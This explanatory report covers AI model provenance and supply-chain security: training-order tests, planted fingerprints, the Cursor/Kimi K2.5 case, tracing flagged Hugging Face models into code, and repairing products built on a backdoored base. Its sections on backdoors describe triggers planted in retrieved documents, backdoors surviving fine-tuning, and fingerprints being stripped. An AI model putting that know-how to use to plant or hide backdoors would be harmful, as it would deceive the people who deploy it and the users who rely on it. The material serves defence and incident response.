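*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of training examples to test whether one model was derived from another. Language models predict recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned model inherits this pattern. The test checks whether a suspect model predicts later examples from the original training run better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled the examples randomly, an independently trained model could show the pattern only by chance, even if it was trained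 on the same data.

Researchers used training order to test the origin of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The correlations with training order were tiny and often took millions of tokens to detect. The test also requires the original training order, which few developers publish.

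### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. Zhu's team describes an earlier method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. To test a suspect model later, the developer enters the first part of the string and checks whether the model completes it. If the missing part were ten random digits, an unrelated model would have a one in 10 billion chance of guessing it.

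A match is therefore strong evidence if the string stayed secret, but the absence of a match proves little. This kind of fingerprint is in effect a harmless backdoor, and further training or merging can weaken it as they can other backdoors. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought to be robust. A developer who reveals the string to convince other people also lets a copier train the model to stop completing it. Fingerprints also can't identify copies made before the developer planted one.

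| Later change to the copy | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Usually still works | Less reliable as the answers change | May fade |
| Merging | Can find the parents if they are among the candidates | Each parent's influence may be weaker | May be diluted |
| Pruning | Needs a method that allows different sizes | Depends on how much the answers change | May be lost |
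| Distillation | Fails if the student starts from new weights | May find similarity without showing its cause | Often lost if the training text omits the string |

Distillation doesn't always hide a model's origin. DistilGPT2 is a small model distilled from GPT-2, and the second weight test from Zhu's team matched the two. This is the expected result if DistilGPT2 started with some of GPT-2's weights.

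### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The files and settings around a model can also point to its origin. Two models may share a tokeniser or an unusual number of layers, or a developer may forget to change an old name in a configuration file. These clues are easy to check but rarely conclusive, because anyone can reuse a public design. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same shape as Llama, but its makers trained it independently.

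A model name in a network request exposed the origin of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor presented it as its own and didn't mention a base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn passed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed each request, and one request contained the name `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" commonly stands for reinforcement learning.

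The name alone could not prove the model's origin, and Cursor had not published weights that anyone could compare. The matter was settled when both companies confirmed the origin.

| Date | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Launch in March 2026 | Cursor announced Composer 2 without naming its base |
| Within hours of Fynn's discovery | Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection with Kimi |
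| 20 March | Moonshot stated that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation |
| Later in March | Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in a technical report |

Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger also acknowledged that the company should have named the base model from the start. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on data that was mostly code. *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush's summary for Cursor, describes the reinforcement learning that followed. Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the finished model. That much further training might have made a comparison of the models' answers inconclusive. If Cursor had changed the model's name, or blocked this kind of interception as it had for its previous model, outsiders might not have found the connection.

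Kimi K2.5's licence allowed Cursor to build on the model but set a condition for large businesses. According to the wording in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an online discussion of the release, a commercial product that uses the model or a derived work must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked why the company had not included the name.

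That doesn't establish a breach. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, but Moonshot did not say whether this one removed the duty to display the name. Moonshot made no complaint and congratulated Cursor on the launch. Cursor also based its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

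### Why training data is harder to trace

A model's weights are harder to trace to its training data than to a parent model, because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent's weights. Each training example changes many weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again. Zhu's team trained two models on identical data and detected no match between their weights. Similar answers don't identify a dataset either, because many datasets contain the same web pages.

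One earlier method checks whether a model does better on its suspected training examples than on similar examples that nobody used for training. Kuditipudi's team points out that this works only if the second set stays secret, because a developer could otherwise train on both sets and remove the difference.

The training-order test can sometimes reveal which data a model learned from. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to a Pythia model whose makers had documented removing duplicates from the training data. The model's memory instead matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so the documentation was almost certainly wrong.

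The researchers could do this because Pythia's makers had published the order of the training data for both versions. Most developers publish neither their data nor its order, partly because of concerns about copyright and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that these developers could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a claim of descent. A dataset's owner would still struggle to use the test against a developer who disclosed nothing, because only the developer would know the order in which the model had seen the data.

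## How are affected products found and repaired?

An alert about an unsafe model normally identifies the model but not the products that use it. For example, an entry in Palo Alto Networks' database of scanned models gives the model's name, the time of the last scan, the verdict "Unsafe" and a code for the type of threat. A company then has to work out whether any of its products contain the model or something made from it. Researchers have a method for doing this with public software, and a company can use much of it on its own code.

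### Searching code for a model

The search works outwards from the unsafe model.

1. Search for the model's full name, including the owner's account name, because many models share the same short name.
2. Parse each matching program to confirm that it loads the model and doesn't just mention it.
3. Follow the `base_model` links on the hub to find models that people made from the unsafe one, and search for their names too.
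4. Check whether the matching projects publish packages or container images. A container image is a ready-to-run copy of a program and the files it needs, which may include a model.
5. Search hosted applications, such as the Spaces on Hugging Face.

Parsing matters because a text search can't tell how a program uses a name. It would find both models in this invented example:

```python
# We also tried example-lab/old-classifier.
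name = "example-lab/new-classifier"
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
```

A parser ignores the comment in the first line and can follow the variable `name` to the function that loads the model. Only the new classifier is in use.

Jewitt and colleagues used a version of this method to build their licence chains. They found model names in Python files from 194,674 GitHub repositories, then compared the parsed code with 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This confirmed that 167,959 of the repositories used a model. The other 26,715 (about 14 per cent) either only mentioned a model or loaded one in a way the list did not cover.

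### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for public uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags were for files that could run code when loaded, backdoors in a model's design, and unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models involved | What they found |
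|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Models made from flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories, mostly container images |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

The count of derivatives is probably much too low, because it includes only models whose publishers declared a flagged model as the base.

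The researchers then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They turned each program into a graph of its structure, the order of its steps and the flow of its data. An algorithm searched these graphs for arrangements that recurred around a flagged model's name. The arrangements fell into four types:

- the program passes the name directly to a loading or downloading function;
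- it stores the name in a variable first;
- it passes the name through one of the project's own functions;
- it loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of the recurring patterns included a check on who made the model or whether its files matched an expected hash. The conditions in the last type had other purposes, such as checking whether a copy was already on disk.

Some of the projects may still check their models. A check that only a few projects make would not recur often enough to appear. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, which would have hidden a pinned revision. And a company may scan models before its programs can reach them, in which case the code would contain no check.

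Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the code would expose a user to the flaw behind each flag. Of the 554 relevant places where a program loaded a flagged model, 553 lacked protection against that flaw. In 272 cases, the program loaded a pickle file with a function that offered no safeguard. In another 261, a safeguard existed but the developers had left it out or switched it off. Some of those 261 may be safe in practice, since recent versions of PyTorch refuse dangerous pickle files by default. None of the 289 models in this part of the study was flagged for a backdoor, so the result covers only unsafe files and operations.

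### One sentiment classifier in 449 repositories

Apart from models made for testing, the flagged model with the most references in code was lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which Nguyen and colleagues shorten to lxyuan/distilbert-student. It classifies text as positive or negative and had more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded.

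The researchers found 594 references to the model in 449 repositories, five of which publish container images. One of the five belongs to Activepieces, a platform for automating routine work, which uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin. The plugin is written in TypeScript, so a search that parsed only Python would have missed it. An image built from such code may not contain the model, because a program can download the weights when it starts or send its text to a hosted copy, so an engineer would have to look inside the image to check.

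The model also appeared in 82 Spaces. Some of them load it directly, so any harmful code in its pickle file could run on Hugging Face's servers. Nguyen and colleagues call this a plausible attack route but do not report that anyone has used it.

Other people had fine-tuned the model into 24 derivatives, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 had switched to the safetensors format. Scanners had not checked most of the others, but several triggered warnings about their pickle files. The researchers suggest that the original flaw may have spread to them.

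Whether a fine-tuned model inherits a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Fine-tuning software normally loads the old weights into memory, changes them and writes the result to a new file. The new file may use the same risky format, but it doesn't normally contain code from the old one, so a warning on a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that malicious code has spread. But a backdoor trained into the weights can survive fine-tuning.

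### False alarms, test models and private software

The study's totals don't show how many products are in danger, partly because a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". In a forum thread, *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a beginner who had followed a Hugging Face tutorial found that a scanner had flagged a file of training settings. JFrog claims that its scanner removes more than 96 per cent of the false alarms that other scanners produce on the hub. JFrog has a commercial interest in that figure, but Qin and colleagues' tests, described earlier, also suggest that false alarms are common.

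The most referenced model in the study was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. It accounted for 976 of the 21,313 occurrences and appeared in 350 repositories. Developers use it mainly in automated tests, so few of these references are likely to lead to a product with customers.

Other limits make the totals too low. The researchers could not search private software, and they would have missed any program that assembles a model's name while running. They also covered only Hugging Face models that one company's scanner had flagged. The 5,040 repositories are best treated as places to investigate, because a reference in code doesn't establish that the program runs that line or that anyone has attacked it.

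### Tracing the document-search assistant

A company can trace its own products much more thoroughly than outsiders can, because it can search its private code and servers. Suppose the laboratory that made the document-search assistant's base model announces that its September 2025 release contains a backdoor and that the March 2026 release corrects it. The company's engineers search their code for the base model's name and find nothing, because the code names only the volunteer's quantised file. If they relied on that search alone, they would wrongly conclude that the assistant was unaffected.

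They start again from the product, searching the code, configuration files and server settings for model names, then the disks and container images for model files. They find the quantised file, the adapter, the embedding model and the software that runs them. They also find another copy of the quantised file in an old container image on a test server.

The engineers then need to know which revision each server has, not just the model's name. If a program downloaded the model in the usual way, the path to the local copy includes the revision's hash, as the examples in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* show. The quantised file is in an ordinary folder, so the engineers calculate its hash and compare it with the hashes of the volunteer's uploads. It matches the upload of 10 June 2026.

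Next, the engineers trace the model's ancestry. The volunteer's description lists the research group's fine-tuned model. The group's bill of materials lists the exact revision of the base model, which is the one in the laboratory's warning. Without that bill of materials, the engineers could have asked the group which release it used, or compared the fine-tuned weights with both releases. The contractor confirms that the adapter belongs to the same fine-tuned model. The embedding model comes from a different family and is unrelated to the alert.

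The engineers could stop there, but having identified every part, they check each one for tampering, age and licence problems.

| Part | Tampering | Age | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Laboratory reports a backdoor | Corrected in March 2026 | Permissive, with full text |
| Fine-tuned model | Signature is valid | Newest version, but made from the bad release | One share-alike dataset, one with an unknown licence |
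| Quantised file | Hash matches the upload | Newest version, with the same bad ancestor | Permissive label, no text |
| Adapter | Hash matches the contractor's copy | Fits only the present model | Contract permits use |
| Embedding model | Files match the pinned revision | No correction announced | 9 of 21 datasets have no declared licence |
| Software | Hashes match the published packages | One package has a known vulnerability | Permissive, with notices |

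The valid signature and matching hashes are no comfort here, because the backdoor was already in the weights that the research group started from.

The engineers record the questions they can't answer, with the date and the name of anyone they asked. They can't tell whether the volunteer converted the model faithfully, because the description doesn't give enough detail to rebuild the file. They also don't know where the dataset with the unknown licence came from, or whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning and quantisation. If the laboratory has published the trigger, they can test it on the exact file and adapter that the assistant loads. A positive result would show that the backdoor survived, but a negative one would rule out only the versions of the trigger they had tried.

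Finally, they rank the problems by who could exploit each one, what an attacker could do with it and how many people it would affect.

1. The vulnerable package comes first if an outsider can reach it over the network, because an attacker could take over the server. Installing the fixed version is also quick.
2. The backdoor comes next. Anyone who can add a document to the company's collection could put the trigger in a passage that the model reads. The assistant can only write answers, so the likely damage is false information.
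3. The old image contains the same bad file, but only a few testers can use it.
4. The licence questions need a lawyer's attention before the company sells the assistant to anyone else.

If the assistant could run commands or send email, the backdoor would probably come first.

### Repairs for each kind of problem

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Malicious code may have run | Isolate the machine, replace every password and key it could reach, then rebuild it |
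| Altered chat template | Load a reviewed template and check what the model did with the old one |
| Vulnerable package | Install the fixed version and rebuild every image that contains the old one |
| Risky file format but no sign of malice | Obtain a safetensors copy, or convert the file on an isolated machine |
| Outdated model | Test the corrected revision, then move the pin |
| Licence conflict | Add missing texts and notices, obtain permission or replace the component |
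| Backdoor in the weights | Replace the model and everything made from its weights |

Deleting a malicious file is not enough if a program has already loaded it, because the code may have copied credentials or installed something else.

Engineers also need to save evidence before deleting anything. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, recommends saving copies of the weights, settings and logs before containing an incident. It also advises keeping the model's raw answers, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Once engineers have one isolated copy of the bad model, they can delete the others.

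Local copies are easy to overlook. Hugging Face's software stores downloads in a cache folder, and according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, it keeps the old files when a program downloads a newer revision. Moving a pin to the corrected model therefore leaves the bad one on disk. Engineers can use the software to list the cached revisions and delete chosen ones, but three details can make the clean-up fail.

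- Revisions share identical files. If the bad weights are in two cached revisions, deleting one revision leaves the weights in place for the other.
- The tool silently ignores a revision that it can't find, so a mistyped hash produces no error.
- Each user or server can have a separate cache, and an engineer can also download a model to an ordinary folder, where a search of the cache won't find it.

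After deleting the bad file, engineers should list the cache again and search the disks for the file's hash. Nous Research describes a newer command that verifies cached files against their checksums. It can detect a damaged or altered copy, but a file that was already harmful when its publisher uploaded it will pass.

Engineers have to rebuild container images from scratch, because an image consists of layers, and deleting a file in a new layer hides it without removing it from the layer below. They then have to replace the running copies, because a program that has loaded the bad model keeps it in memory until it stops. Restoring an old image from storage or a backup can also bring the model back months later.

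### When to retrain from a clean base

It is hard to be certain that a model made from a backdoored one has been repaired. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026), joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of eight countries, suggests that pruning, compression and fine-tuning can reduce some kinds of poisoning but often worsen performance. These methods are reasonable ways to lower risk, but they don't restore confidence in a model with a known backdoor. Zhan and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning. Even planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it doesn't always remove the original.

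A company that needs to be sure of removing a backdoor in the weights has to rebuild the derived model from a clean base. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly advises companies to "recreate or retrain from trusted baselines". This is professional guidance, not an experimental result, but the reasoning is sound because a model that never contained the bad weights can't inherit a backdoor from them.

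For the assistant, this means the research group, the volunteer and the contractor each redo their part, starting from the March 2026 release. The document index can stay, because the embedding model was not affected. If the research group no longer maintains its model, the company could do the fine-tuning itself if it can get the data. Choosing a different model may be cheaper. In the meantime, the company can switch the assistant off or let it return the relevant passages without a written answer.

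Retraining works only if the training data is clean as well. If the research group's question-and-answer collection had been poisoned, fine-tuning on it again could put the backdoor into the new model too. Engineers therefore need to know at which stage the backdoor entered. If they can't find out, they should replace both the base model and the data.

Most other problems don't require retraining. Malicious code in a pickle file, a bad chat template and a vulnerable package are all outside the weights. If the weights are sound, engineers can keep them and replace the rest. But if malicious code ran on the machine where someone trained a derivative model, it could have altered that model or its training data, so the derivative also needs investigation.

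### Official guidance and a real case

Official guidance is more detailed on how to prepare to trace affected products than on how to trace them. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise organisations to keep bills of materials, a registry of approved model versions and an incident response plan for their AI supply chain, and to require suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents. The guidance does not explain how to find or withdraw every product derived from a bad model.

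In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which is a software package rather than a model, developers worked back from a symptom to the affected component. After hidden miners turned up in ComfyUI and comic-translate, developers traced the cause and shared fixes in public discussions, according to Nguyen and colleagues' earlier study of such posts. The main thread attracted more than 150 interactions. A hidden miner is relatively easy to notice because it uses a lot of computing power, whereas a dormant backdoor in a model would produce no such symptom.

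The same study found far more repairs for software than for models and data. In the posts, the researchers recorded 201 dependency problems and 192 solutions for dependencies and the supply chain, such as upgrading, replacing or removing a package. They recorded 164 problems with models but only 33 solutions, and 77 problems with data but only six solutions. Solutions in one group sometimes applied to problems in another, so the counts don't give success rates, but they suggest that a developer who discovers a bad dataset will find less practical help than one who discovers a bad package.

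### Why a hub can't recall a model

A model hub has no records linking a downloaded model to the products built from it, whereas a car maker can use serial numbers and registration records to find recalled cars and write to their owners.

| Stage of a recall | Car | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the faulty items | Serial numbers | Revision hashes, if users kept them |
| Find the owners | Registration records | Download counts, which don't identify products |
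| Warn them | Letters to owners | A notice on the model's page |
| Repair the fault | A garage replaces the part | Each developer has to rebuild the product |
| Measure progress | Garages report completed repairs | Nobody keeps a central count |

A hub can disable a repository to stop new downloads. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model once its weights are public. People can keep using their copies or upload them elsewhere, as happened with one of the malicious models of November 2026. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If OpenAI found a serious flaw in it, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. With a model that runs on its own servers,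 OpenAI could correct the flaw for every customer at once.

Disabling a repository can also act as a crude warning, because programs that try to download the model get an error. Programs with a local copy may keep working, so companies that keep their own copies to protect against tampering can't rely on a failed download to alert them and need to follow security notices instead.

Tools such as Dependabot and pip-audit alert developers to known flaws in their software packages, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They propose machine-readable vulnerability records that would carry over from a model to its derivatives, packages and applications. They also suggest adding warnings to the functions that download models. Many AI libraries use the same few download functions from Hugging Face, so one change to those functions could warn users of all these libraries.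 The warnings would still miss programs that load a saved copy without contacting Hugging Face, and derivatives whose publishers never named the model they were built from.
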